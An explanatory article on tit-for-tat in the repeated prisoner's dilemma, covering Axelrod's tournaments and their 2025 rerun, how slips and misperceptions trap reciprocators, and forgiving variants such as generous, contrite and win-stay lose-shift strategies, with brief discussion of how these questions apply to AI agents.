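# Does tit-for-tat work for AI agents when there is noise, anonymity and a changing set of partners?

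## What is tit-for-tat, and what does its success depend on?

Tit-for-tat is a strategy for two players who deal with each other repeatedly. A player who follows it cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made the strategy famous with two computer tournaments, both of which it won, and a book about them, *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). It became the standard model of how self-interested parties can cooperate without a government or court to force them, and Axelrod applied it to legislators, firms, soldiers and bacteria. AI agents, meaning programs that choose and act for their owners with little supervision, can face similar situations. It is not obvious how much of the result holds for them, because it depends on a very simple game and several other conditions.

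### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher invented the prisoner's dilemma in about 1950, and A. W. Tucker formalised it soon afterwards. The name comes from a story in which the police question two accomplices separately, and each can confess against the other in the hope of a lighter sentence. In the abstract version, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Four payoffs are possible: T (temptation) for defecting on a cooperator, R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection, and S (the sucker's payoff) for cooperating with a defector. Axelrod's point values, now conventional, are:

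| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Player defects | T = 5 | P = 1 |

If the partner cooperates, defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. If the partner defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting earns more points either way, so a player who cares only about its own score defects. The partner reasons the same way, so each gets 1 point, when mutual cooperation would have given each 3.

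Any payoffs ranked T > R > P > S produce this trap. The definition also requires R to exceed the average of T and S (here 3 against 2.5), since otherwise the players could escape the dilemma by taking turns exploiting each other.

In theory, repeating the game does not lead to cooperation if both players know the number of rounds. Both defect in the last round because no later round remains in which they could be punished for it. Since both can foresee this, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument fails only when the players cannot tell which round will be the last.

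### When tit-for-tat is a best reply to itself

The continuation probability, δ, is the chance that another round follows the current one. A payoff in the next round therefore counts δ times as much as the same payoff now. Axelrod uses the same number to account for impatience too. One point per round is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ) in total, so a player who always cooperates with a tit-for-tat partner collects R/(1 − δ).

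To find the best response to tit-for-tat, a player only needs to compare steady cooperation with two alternatives, defecting forever and alternating between defection and cooperation. This is because tit-for-tat's next move depends only on the player's last one. Once the player has cooperated, the partner will cooperate next, just as at the start, so whatever was worth doing at the start is worth doing again.

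A permanent defector earns T once and P from then on, a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Steady cooperation is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the standard payoffs this is 2/4, or 1/2. An alternating player earns T, then S while the partner retaliates, then T again, for a total of (T + δS)/(1 − δ²). Steady cooperation is at least as good when

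R/(1 − δ) ≥ (T + δS)/(1 − δ²), which simplifies to δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

This is 2/3. A single defection gains 2 points now, but returning to cooperation loses 3 points in the next round, so continued cooperation is at least as good only if the next round counts at least two thirds as much as this one. Tit-for-tat is a best reply to itself only when δ meets both thresholds, and with these payoffs the one for alternation is stricter. The totals below show how the best reply to a tit-for-tat partner changes as δ falls.

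| δ | Always cooperate | Alternate, defecting first | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30.00 | 26.32 | 14.00 |
| 0.6 | 7.50 | 7.81 | 6.50 |
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 5.21 | 5.25 |

A δ of 2/3 means an expected total of three rounds, which a lasting relationship easily provides but a passing one may not. Axelrod's best-known example is the trench warfare of the First World War, where the same small units faced each other for long periods and often held their fire as long as the other side did. In mobile warfare, a unit met a new enemy at each engagement and had no reason to start holding its fire. Cooperation can also break down when people expect a relationship to end. When a manufacturer starts to fail, even good customers find excuses not to pay, because they no longer expect to need its goodwill.

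Meeting the thresholds makes cooperation stable but not inevitable. Universal defection is an equilibrium at every value of δ, meaning that no player gains by changing its strategy alone, because a lone cooperator among defectors can only lose. Axelrod shows how reciprocity could still become established. At δ = 0.9, defectors earn 10 points per pairing with each other. A tit-for-tat player earns 9 against a defector and 30 against another tit-for-tat player. It therefore does better than the defectors if more than one in 21 of its pairings, about 5 percent, are with other tit-for-tat players. They have to arrive in a cluster, because they would hardly ever meet if they were scattered at random through a large population.

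### The two tournaments

No strategy is best against every partner. The best reply to a player who always defects is to defect too. But if δ is high, it is best never to defect against a player who cooperates until the first defection and then never cooperates again. The proof about tit-for-tat therefore covers only a partner who also plays tit-for-tat. To find out how strategies do against a mix of other strategies, Axelrod asked people to send in programs and played them against one another.

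For his first tournament, described in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980), Axelrod recruited mainly experts in game theory. Each of the fourteen entries played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random, and the highest total score won. Two programs that always cooperated with each other would each have earned 600 points in a game, and two that always defected would each have earned 200. Tit-for-tat, submitted by the psychologist and mathematician Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest entry and came first, averaging 504 points per game.

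The second tournament, which researchers reproduced in 2025, drew 62 entrants from six countries, all of whom had read a detailed analysis of the first. The random program brought the field to 63. This time each round had a 0.00346 chance of being the last (δ = 0.99654), so nobody could plan around a known last round. Only Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat, and it won again, averaging 434.7 points against 433.9 for the runner-up. Unbroken cooperation would have earned 453.

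Axelrod credited the wins to several properties, one of which is that tit-for-tat is "nice", meaning it never defects first. In the first tournament, the top eight programs were all nice and averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401. In the second, all but one of the top fifteen were nice and all but one of the bottom fifteen were not. Joss, a program that played tit-for-tat except that it defected after one in ten of its partner's cooperative moves, shows why niceness helped. In one game against tit-for-tat, two of these extra defections set off a cycle of retaliation that ended in permanent mutual defection from round 26. The programs scored 241 and 236, when each could have scored 600.

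Tit-for-tat is also provocable, because it retaliates immediately after a defection, and forgiving, because it retaliates only once for each defection. How much forgiveness works best depends on the other players' strategies. A program that defected only after two defections in a row would have won the first tournament. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, and it finished 24th. One of its opponents, Tester, defected in the first round and, if its partner didn't retaliate, soon settled into defecting every other round, so a program that waited for two defections in a row never retaliated against it.

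The remaining two properties are less intuitive. Tit-for-tat is not envious, in that it never defects more often than its partner and so can never outscore it. It won by doing nearly as well as many partners who did well themselves. It is also simple, or "clear", as Axelrod more often puts it, because a partner can quickly work out that cooperation will bring cooperation. Short programs scored no better on average than long ones in the second tournament, so simple code was not an advantage in itself.

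Axelrod tested how much tit-for-tat's second victory depended on which programs had entered. Tit-for-tat won five of six hypothetical versions of the tournament, each giving much greater weight to one type of opponent, and came second in the other. He also ran a simulation in which each program's share of the population grew or shrank each generation according to its score. Programs that relied on exploiting weak opponents spread at first, then died out as those opponents disappeared. Tit-for-tat held the lead for a thousand generations.

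Others have found the result more fragile. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reused the scores from the first tournament in a different format. (This is Amnon Rapoport, not the Anatol Rapoport who entered tit-for-tat.) They divided the 15 programs into three groups of five, sent the three group winners to a final, and repeated this for all 756,756 possible divisions. Tit-for-tat won 11 percent of these tournaments, while two other nice programs won 30 and 25 percent. They also ranked the programs by how many opponents each had outscored, and tit-for-tat came last with none.

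The second objection is weaker. As Axelrod points out, a player who cares only about finishing ahead of its partner is playing a zero-sum game, where permanent defection is always best, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The change of format is harder to dismiss, because tit-for-tat no longer wins even though success is still measured Axelrod's way. The case for niceness holds up under the new format, where the eight nice programs together took 99.7 percent of the wins. The tournaments are strong evidence for a family of reciprocal strategies, but much weaker evidence that tit-for-tat is the best of them.

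### What the model takes for granted

Both the proof and the tournaments assume that the same partners meet often enough for δ to exceed its thresholds, and that each player recognises the other, remembers their past moves and sees correctly what the other did. The proof also requires that the players not know when the game will end. The tournaments depended less on this condition. Everyone in the first one knew that round 200 would be the last, yet the nice programs cooperated until almost the end, and Axelrod found that differences in their endgames hardly affected the scores.

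The players also lack some possible remedies. They cannot make binding promises or leave a bad partner. They also cannot learn how a partner has treated anyone else, so all their reciprocity is direct, meaning that each player treats a partner according to how that partner has treated it.

The main conditions can fail in several ways, including slips and misperceptions. In a slip, or error of action, a player does the opposite of what it intended, and both players see the result. In a misperception, or error of observation, one player misreads the other's move, and from then on the two remember different histories. Axelrod's basic model contains neither, but he reran the first tournament with a 1 percent chance that a player would misread any given move. Defection rose a good deal, but tit-for-tat still finished first.

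Under anonymity, players cannot tell which member of the population they are facing or whether they have faced it before. Tit-for-tat can still work if the partner never changes. Examples in a chapter by Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton include a hermit crab and its sea anemone, which don't need to recognise each other because they stay in continuous contact, and cleaner fish, whose fixed home on a reef lets the same clients find them again.

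Under random matching, each player faces someone drawn at random from the population every round. With 100 players, the chance of meeting the same partner in the next round is 1 in 99. Even a player who remembers exactly who defected may therefore wait a long time for a chance to retaliate.

A newcomer is a player about whom nobody has any record. Tit-for-tat opens with cooperation, so it cooperates with every newcomer in the first round. Where players can easily change identities, some apparent newcomers will be old defectors who have replaced an identity that had a bad record, a practice known as whitewashing.

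### Three things that "transfer to AI agents" can mean

In one meaning of the question, a developer programs tit-for-tat into an agent and wants to know how well it will score with the partners it is likely to meet. This is the closest to Axelrod's own question, and the answer depends on the partners and on which of the conditions above hold. His tournaments may overstate how well tit-for-tat would do because, as Axelrod concedes, part of its success might have come from entrants who expected to meet it and designed their programs to work well with it. Partners whose designers didn't expect to meet it would be a harder test.

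Another meaning is that agents learn reciprocity without anyone writing the rule, by adjusting their behaviour through trial and error to raise their own payoffs. Axelrod thought that trial-and-error learning could produce reciprocity, as could imitation or the blind selection of whatever succeeds. The δ thresholds do not determine whether agents will learn it. When δ meets them, no player gains by abandoning tit-for-tat against a partner who uses it, but permanent defection is also a best response to a permanent defector, so a learner could settle on either.

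In the first tournament, the program Downing continually estimated how often its partner cooperated after Downing cooperated and after it defected, then chose the move with the best long-run return. Its initial estimates treated the partner as unresponsive, so it defected in the first two rounds, and the resulting retaliation contributed to its tenth-place finish. With more optimistic initial estimates, it would have won. Axelrod criticises programs that maximise in this way for treating the other player as a fixed part of the environment, when that player is adapting too. An independent learner, the simplest kind of learning agent to put into such a game, makes the same assumption.

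The last meaning concerns language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it. A researcher can describe the game to a model in words, ask it for a move each round, and check whether its moves look like tit-for-tat. The resemblance can mislead, because tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation and permanent retaliation all cooperate every round against a partner who never defects. A researcher can distinguish the three only if the partner defects and then returns to cooperation. The model may also be repeating something from its training text, since people have written so much about this game and this strategy.

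The three questions can have different answers for the same setting. A hand-written tit-for-tat could score well in a market where learning agents would never discover it. Learning agents could settle on a more forgiving kind of reciprocity, and so cooperate without using tit-for-tat itself. A language model could return defection for defection in a game it recognises, but behave quite differently when the same payoffs are presented as a negotiation over delivery dates.

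## What does one mistake do to two tit-for-tat players?

Suppose players A and B both follow tit-for-tat and have cooperated for three rounds. In round 4, A defects by mistake. In round 5, each player copies what the other did in round 4, so B defects and A cooperates. They swap roles in round 6 and in every round after that.

| Round | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's move | C | D (slip) | C | D | C |
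| B's move | C | C | D | C | D |
| A's payoff | 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B's payoff | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Both players have followed the rule since round 4, and nothing in the rule will stop the alternation. Each now averages 2.5 points a round, down from 3 under mutual cooperation.

Only another slip can end the cycle. In each round, one player is due to defect and the other to cooperate. If the first cooperates by mistake, both have cooperated and cooperation resumes. If the second defects by mistake, both have defected, and they keep defecting for 1 point a round. These two slips are equally likely. Mutual defection also lasts until somebody slips, and a single slip only returns the players to alternating.

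### The long-run payoff

To find out how much time the players spend in each condition, let each player's move come out wrong with probability ε, independently of the other's. The last round had one of four outcomes: CC, CD, DC or DD, with A's move written first. Because tit-for-tat looks back only one round, that outcome fixes the probabilities for the next round. A process of this kind, in which the present state is all that matters for the next one, is a Markov chain. Its transition probabilities are:

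| Last round | Next: CC | Next: CD | Next: DC | Next: DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | (1 − ε)² | ε(1 − ε) | ε(1 − ε) | ε² |
| CD | ε(1 − ε) | ε² | (1 − ε)² | ε(1 − ε) |
| DC | ε(1 − ε) | (1 − ε)² | ε² | ε(1 − ε) |
| DD | ε² | ε(1 − ε) | ε(1 − ε) | (1 − ε)² |

After CD, for example, where A cooperated and B defected, A intends to defect and B to cooperate. The next round is DC if neither slips, CC if only A slips, DD if only B slips, and CD again if both slip.

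Each row must add up to 1, and here each column does too. So if all four outcomes have probability 1/4 in one round, each has probability 1/4 × 1 = 1/4 in the next and in every later round. No other distribution stays constant in this way, because for any ε strictly between 0 and 1 the players can get from every outcome to every other. Yi, Baek and Choi (2016), in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, use this property to ignore opening moves. The first moves would decide which loop two such players stay in forever if there were no errors, but errors take them out of any loop after on the order of 1/ε rounds, and the long-run frequencies are the same wherever they started.

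The average payoff is therefore (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points a round, the same as if both players chose their moves by tossing coins. This average does not depend on the error rate, because making slips ten times rarer makes each spell of cooperation, alternation or mutual defection about ten times longer.

*The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that arbitrarily little noise is enough to damage tit-for-tat's performance drastically. *Another side of Tit For Tat* (Glynatsi, 2017) simulated matches of 500 rounds at various noise levels and found that tit-for-tat scored the same on average against itself as against a player who cooperated at random half the time.

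Misreading a move does the same damage to two tit-for-tat players as making a wrong move. If B misreads A's cooperation as a defection, B defects next, just as if B had read it correctly and then defected by mistake. The two kinds of error have different effects only for strategies that use more of the history than the partner's last move.

*Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) covers games in which the players take turns instead of moving at the same time. Each move then copies the one immediately before it, so a single slip makes both players defect on every move until the next slip. Over a long game they still defect half the time, but in unbroken stretches.

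### Why short experiments can miss the effect

The long-run average says nothing about how soon the damage arrives. To find that out, trace one of A's moves backwards. A's move in round 10 copies B's in round 9, which copies A's in round 8, and so on back to an opening move that was meant to be cooperative. Each step has probability ε of reversing the move. The move in round n is cooperative if the number of reversals is even, which has probability

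½ [1 + (1 − 2ε)ⁿ].

B's move in the same round comes from a separate chain of copies, so the two moves are independent. If q = (1 − 2ε)ⁿ, each player's expected payoff in round n is 2.25 + q − q²/4. It starts close to 3 and falls towards 2.25 as q shrinks.

When ε is 1 percent, at least one player slips in about 2 percent of rounds, so the first slip comes after about 50 rounds on average. The next table gives the expected payoff per round, averaged over games of different lengths.

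| Rounds in the game | Chance of no slip (ε = 1%) | Average payoff (ε = 1%) | Average payoff (ε = 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 2.94 | 2.56 |
| 50 | 37% | 2.77 | 2.32 |
| 200 | 2% | 2.46 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | 2.29 | 2.25 |

Tit-for-tat does not cope well with noise, but this can be hard to see unless the games are long or the error rate is high. If a researcher tested two agents in ten-round games with 1 percent noise, four games out of five would contain no slip, and the average score would be within 2 percent of the score for full cooperation.

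This also complicates the advice to make relationships last. A high continuation probability makes reciprocity worthwhile, but it also means a slip can lower scores for more rounds. With ε at 1 percent and δ at 0.9, the players expect ten rounds and average 2.90 points a round. With the same ε and the δ of Axelrod's second tournament, 0.99654, they average 2.38.

### Why retaliating against a slip is a bad reply

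Without errors, tit-for-tat is a best reply to itself if δ is at least 2/3. Slips undo this result. Suppose B has just defected by mistake while A cooperated. B will copy A's cooperation in the next round. If A retaliates, as tit-for-tat requires, A earns T, then S, then T again, and so on. If A cooperates instead, both players are cooperating again at once and A earns R every round. The 2/3 threshold came from this same comparison, so when δ is above 2/3, A does better by not retaliating.

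So when δ is above 2/3 and slips are rare, a player whose partner uses tit-for-tat does better by ignoring the partner's slip, which a player who always cooperates does automatically. Yi and colleagues use an unconditional cooperator paired with a tit-for-tat player as the worked example of their method. When both players slip 1 percent of the time, the unconditional cooperator averages about 2.96 points in the long run, compared with 2.25 for a tit-for-tat player against the same tit-for-tat partner.

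Unconditional cooperation is not a solution, though, because defectors can exploit it. Yi and colleagues describe a population of tit-for-tat players that drifts towards unconditional cooperation, after which defectors can invade. Any fix has to forgive mistakes but still punish some defections.

### Axelrod's second tournament, run again

The chain describes two tit-for-tat players playing only each other. In a tournament, a strategy's rank also depends on how it does against everyone else and on how badly noise hurts its rivals. Knight, Campbell and colleagues tested this in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025). The Fortran code of the original entries survives, but the program that ran the tournament does not. The researchers connected the old code to Axelrod-Python, an open-source library of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. This let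 them run the entries almost exactly as written.

Knight and colleagues first repeated Axelrod's tournament 25,000 times without noise. Axelrod had drawn five game lengths at random in advance and used the same five for every pair, so the published ranking came from a single set of random draws. The repeats used those lengths too, though Knight and colleagues had to infer one of them from the reported average. Tit-for-tat won about 63 percent of the repeats, and a program by Otto Borufsen, third in the original, won 31 percent. Tit-for-tat was therefore the most likely winner in 1980, but Borufsen's program might well have won with other random draws.

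Borufsen's program, labelled k42r in the code, is a more elaborate tit-for-tat. It has routines for escaping alternating retaliation and mutual defection, the two patterns in which mistakes trap a pair of tit-for-tat players. Every 25 rounds it also checks how often its partner has cooperated, and it switches to defection if the partner seems to be playing randomly or mostly defecting.

The original runner-up, a program by Danny Champion, fell to 12th. Its code had a bug that could carry a count over from one game to the next, and the researchers corrected it. It is unclear whether the bug affected Axelrod's own results.

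Tit-for-tat also usually won when Knight and colleagues added more strategies to the original tournament. The library holds 209 strategies that were not in it, and they worked out the result of adding every possible set of one, two, three or four of these, almost 79 million tournaments in all. Tit-for-tat won 85 percent of the tournaments with one added strategy, 72 percent with two, 61 percent with three and 75 percent with four.

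In a blog post of the same title (2025), Knight argues that it is a mistake to take this as evidence that tit-for-tat is strong in general, because the original field suited it unusually well. The field's behaviour supports his argument. The programs cooperated in 75 percent of their moves on average, and programmers had designed many of them to resemble tit-for-tat or cooperate well with it. A handful of newcomers cannot change a field of 63 such programs much.

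When the researchers gave every move a 1 percent chance of being reversed, average cooperation fell from 0.75 to 0.65 and tit-for-tat dropped from first place to 28th. The new winner was k65r, which had finished 47th in the original tournament and which Axelrod-Python's *Overview of past Tournaments* attributes to Mark F. Batell. Borufsen's program finished tenth according to the paper's text and eighth according to its chart of the rankings.

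The cooperation rates suggest that noise does not simply call for more forgiveness. Batell's program cooperated in 61 percent of its moves, less than the average for the field, while tit-for-tat cooperated in 70 percent, more than the average. John Maynard Smith's more forgiving entry fell from 24th to 38th. Forgiveness lets two reciprocators resume cooperating after a mistake, but many of the 63 programs were not reciprocators, and Knight and colleagues found that programs that cooperated less than their partners tended to do better.

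They also point out that the noisy test is not entirely fair, because the entrants of 1980 had no reason to expect errors. Many would probably have included some way of correcting or forgiving them if the rules had mentioned noise. The ranking shows how programs built for a noiseless game perform in a noisy one, but not what the same people would have submitted for a noisy tournament.

Tit-for-tat had fared better when Axelrod reran his first tournament with misperceptions, where it stayed first because noise hurt its rivals more. Axelrod noticed long echoes of retaliation, but found that a further misperception often ended them, whereas many of the other programs were less forgiving and got stuck for longer. The second tournament was larger and included programs that handled errors better, by design or not. The two reruns used different sets of programs and different kinds of error, so their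 results are compatible. Together they suggest that tit-for-tat's rank under noise depends heavily on who else is playing.

### Larger and more varied fields

Knight and colleagues then added more strategies, starting with those from a 2012 tournament by Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin. Cooperation stayed high, at about 73 percent. Without noise, two variants of tit-for-tat that sometimes forgive a defection came first and third, Borufsen's program came second, and tit-for-tat came fourth.

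The largest field combined the original programs and the whole library into 272 strategies. The next table compares the ranks of tit-for-tat, Borufsen's program and the best original entry in that field.

| Noise among 272 strategies | Tit-for-tat | Borufsen's program | Best original entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57th | 16th | 16th (Borufsen) |
| 1% | 70th | 25th | 5th (Batell) |
| 5% | 69th | 21st | 3rd (Dawes and Batell) |

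Even without noise, tit-for-tat finished far from the top. For eleven of the top fifteen strategies, people chose only a general form of program, such as a small neural network or a table of responses, and a computer adjusted it over many games to raise its score. Some of these strategies came from evolutionary algorithms, which keep and vary the most successful candidates, and others from particle swarm optimisation, which moves a group of candidates towards the best settings found so far. The overall winner cooperated in 76 percent of its moves.

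These trained strategies cooperated readily with one another but much less with weak opponents, and they seem to have earned part of their lead by exploiting the weak ones. Tit-for-tat cannot do that, but this mattered little in the original tournament because most of the programs it met were reciprocators too. In a population with many exploitable programs, a strategy that can identify them has an advantage.

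## Which forgiving variants survive mistakes, and what do they give up?

Researchers have proposed several ways to make tit-for-tat forgive mistakes without making deliberate defection profitable. We can test them all on the previous section's example, in which A defects by mistake in round 4.

### Generous tit-for-tat

A player using generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after its partner cooperates. After a defection, it still cooperates with a fixed probability g and otherwise retaliates. In round 5, B forgives A's slip with probability g, and both players go back to cooperating. If B retaliates, A has the same chance of forgiving B in round 6, and so on. If g is 1/3, a slip leads to two retaliations on average.

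A higher g restores cooperation sooner, but if it is too high, the partner does better by defecting on purpose. In a long game without errors, one deliberate defection gains T − R and the retaliation costs R − S, as against tit-for-tat, but the generous player retaliates only with probability 1 − g. The defection does not pay if (1 − g)(R − S) is at least T − R. A permanent defector earns T in a fraction g of the rounds and P in the rest, which is no better than R if g is at most (R − P)/(T − P). The largest safe forgiveness is the smaller of the two limits:

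g = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}

With the standard payoffs the two limits are 1/3 and 1/2, so a player can forgive at most a third of defections. If the game may end before the other player can retaliate, the first limit falls to 1 − (T − R)/(δ(R − S)), where δ is the probability of another round. This is 0.26 when δ is 0.9. It reaches zero when δ is 2/3, the lowest value at which tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation, so at that point a player cannot forgive any defections.

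Suppose two players with g = 1/3 each slip 1 percent of the time. Each cooperates with probability 0.99 after the other cooperates, and with probability 1/3 × 0.99 + 2/3 × 0.01, or about 0.337, after the other defects. Their long-run cooperation rate q satisfies q = 0.99q + 0.337(1 − q), so q is about 0.97. They average 2.97 points a round, compared with 2.25 for two tit-for-tat players.

Against a permanent defector, generous tit-for-tat earns 0.67 points a round and the defector earns 2.33. Tit-for-tat would earn 1. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, point out that generous tit-for-tat does very poorly in a population of defectors. It needs some other strategy to reduce their numbers first.

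### Win-stay lose-shift

A player using win-stay lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, repeats its last move after a good payoff (T or R) and changes it after a bad one (P or S). Two such players recover from the slip in two rounds.

| Round | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's move | C | D (slip) | D | C |
| B's move | C | C | D | C |
| A's payoff | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| B's payoff | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

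When A defects by mistake, it earns T and so defects again, while B earns S and so switches to defection. Both then earn P and switch back to cooperation. With mistakes in 1 percent of moves, they average 2.95 points a round.

The rule also exploits unconditional cooperators. If a win-stay lose-shift player defects against one by mistake, it earns T and keeps defecting until the next mistake. This stops the population from drifting towards unconditional cooperation, which is how defectors can invade a tit-for-tat population. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, reported that the rule did unexpectedly well in evolutionary simulations.

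Permanent defectors exploit win-stay lose-shift badly. It treats mutual defection as a bad payoff and switches back to cooperation each time, so its payoffs alternate between S and P, for an average of 0.5, while the defector's alternate between T and P. A player facing win-stay lose-shift therefore compares T followed by P with two rounds of R. Boerlijst and colleagues give the condition for stability as R + δR > T + δP, which amounts to 2R > T + P in a very long game.

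The standard payoffs narrowly fail this test because 2R and T + P both equal 6. For any δ below 1, defection scores higher because the 5 points come first. If T were 4.5 instead of 5, the rule would be stable for any δ above 0.75.

### Contrite tit-for-tat

The economist Robert Sugden proposed contrite tit-for-tat in 1986. Its players keep track of who is at fault by giving each player a standing, which is good at the start. A contrite player defects when it is in good standing and its partner is not, and otherwise cooperates. A player that defects in any other situation is in bad standing until it cooperates.

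A's slip in round 4 puts A at fault. B defects in round 5 without losing its good standing, while A accepts the punishment by cooperating. That restores A's standing, and both cooperate from round 6. When 1 percent of moves are slips, the players average 2.98 points a round. A permanent defector can exploit a player using this strategy only in the first round, because a partner who never cooperates never regains good standing.

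This works only if the players agree on who is at fault. Boerlijst and colleagues trace what happens when A cooperates in round 4 but B misreads the move as a defection.

| Round | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's move | C (B sees D) | C | D | C |
| B's move | C | D | C | D |
| At fault afterwards, according to A | Nobody | B | Nobody | B |
| At fault afterwards, according to B | A | Nobody | A | Nobody |

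B thinks its defection in round 5 is a justified punishment, but A sees it as unprovoked and retaliates in round 6. B believes the matter is closed by then, so it treats A's retaliation as a new offence and retaliates in turn. Neither player ever thinks itself at fault, so neither is ever contrite. Without contrition the rule works like ordinary tit-for-tat, and if the only errors are misperceptions, two contrite players earn the same 2.25 points in the long run.

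Generous tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift can both recover from a misread move, because neither requires the players to agree on who defected first. A generous player may forgive a defection whatever caused it. When two players use win-stay lose-shift and one misreads cooperation as defection, that player defects in the next round, both defect in the round after that, and then both cooperate again.

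### Rules with longer memories

Yi and colleagues searched for strategies that meet three requirements. A strategy should return to cooperation with a copy of itself after rare mistakes, exploit unconditional cooperators so that they cannot spread, and never let a partner exploit it repeatedly. They found that no deterministic rule that looks back one round or less meets all three. Of the 65,536 such rules that look back two rounds, four do, and only one of those also recovers when both players make a mistake at once.

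That rule is tit-for-tat with a routine for correcting the player's own slips. After a slip, the player does the opposite of its partner's last move until both are cooperating again, or until the partner has defected twice in a row while the player cooperated. After A slips in round 4, both defect in round 5, A cooperates while B defects in round 6, and both cooperate in round 7. Each player scores 6 points over rounds 4 to 6, so neither gains from the slip. A partner cannot trigger the routine, because it starts only when the player itself departs from tit-for-tat.

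Misperception is again the weak point, because a misread move leaves two such players taking turns defecting, as in tit-for-tat, until one of them slips. Yi and colleagues therefore claim resistance to misperceptions only when these are much rarer than slips. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (2020) describes CAPRI, a rule that looks back three rounds. The extra round lets a player make up for a slip just by accepting punishment, as a contrite player does, without becoming exploitable.

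Boerlijst and colleagues propose "prudent Pavlov", a rule that copes with both kinds of error. It behaves like win-stay lose-shift, except that after defecting, a player normally waits for two rounds of mutual defection before cooperating again. With the standard payoffs, it is stable when δ is above about 0.62, whereas win-stay lose-shift is never stable. But it takes longer to restore cooperation after an error, so two players who slip 1 percent of the time average about 2.91 points. It also still cooperates with a permanent defector every third round.

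*Evolution of cooperation through cumulative reciprocity* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) defines a player who tracks how many more times its partner has defected than it has, over the whole history, and cooperates unless that difference exceeds a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 1, B keeps cooperating after A's slip, so both cooperate in round 5. If A slips again before B does, B defects once, which brings the difference back down to 1, and cooperation resumes. By the paper's formula, two such players cooperate in 98.7 percent of moves when 1 percent of moves are slips.

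A partner can exploit the tolerance only at the start, because once the difference reaches the limit, the player answers each further defection as tit-for-tat would. Li and colleagues prove that the two players' long-run payoffs are equal, whatever the partner does and however common slips are. But the rule does not sustain cooperation with every cooperative partner. With slips, a cumulative reciprocator and a win-stay lose-shift player reach all four outcomes equally often, so each averages 2.25 points a round.

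The analysis by Li and colleagues covers only slips. Later rounds do not correct misperceptions in a running count, so each time a player misreads cooperation as defection, the two players' records move further apart. With a tolerance of 1, three such misreadings between the two players prevent steady cooperation, and at a 1 percent error rate they take about 150 rounds to accumulate. From then on, the pair behaves exactly like two tit-for-tat players. Li and colleagues also simulated a version that discounts old rounds, which should let such disagreements fade.

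The next table gives long-run average payoffs per round, which follow from the rules themselves. The last column assumes no errors.

| Strategy | With its own kind, 1% slips | With its own kind, 1% misperceptions | With a permanent defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1.00 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (g = 1/3) | 2.97 | 2.98 | 0.67 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 2.95 | 2.95 | 0.50 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2.98 | 2.25 | 1.00 |
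| Cumulative reciprocity (tolerance 1) | 2.99 | 2.25 | 1.00 |

The two rules here that survive misperceptions also lose the most to a defector. Choosing a rule for a pair of agents therefore requires knowing whether errors are likely in acting or in observing. Contrition and counting are safe and give up little if both agents can read the same reliable log of moves, but they are risky if each agent has to infer what the other did.

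### Tests against mixed opponents

Wu and Axelrod's *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995) used tournaments, simulated evolution and theoretical analysis to compare generosity, contrition and win-stay lose-shift when players sometimes make mistakes. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise. Contrite tit-for-tat did even better against players that had adapted, because it restored cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation. Win-stay lose-shift was not robust.

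Contrite and generous tit-for-tat differ in whose mistakes they can correct. A contrite player makes up only for its own mistakes. If its partner uses ordinary tit-for-tat and defects by mistake, the contrite player retaliates, the partner retaliates in turn, and the cycle continues. A generous player can end the cycle no matter who started it. Contrition therefore works best when a player's partners are also contrite.

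Win-stay lose-shift did poorly in the tournament despite its earlier success in evolutionary simulations. In those simulations, other strategies can drive out defectors before it spreads, whereas a tournament player has to face every program entered. Its success also depends on the payoffs. Li and colleagues let cumulative reciprocity compete with 14,641 strategies that look back one round, at a 1 percent error rate. They varied the reward R and left the other payoffs at their standard values. Cumulative reciprocity dominated when R was below 3.625, forgiving versions of tit-for-tat between 3.625 and 3.675, and win-stay lose-shift above that. In a very long game, win-stay lose-shift is already stable once R exceeds 3, so it met the stability condition at values of R where other strategies still dominated.

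Li and colleagues also had people play the game in pairs for at least 20 rounds. When the software reversed 10 percent of moves, cumulative reciprocity with a tolerance of 3 was the only one of eight strategies that correctly predicted all 20 decisions of a substantial number of participants. The display may have contributed to this result, since it showed in every round how often each player had cooperated so far, which is almost exactly the information the strategy uses.

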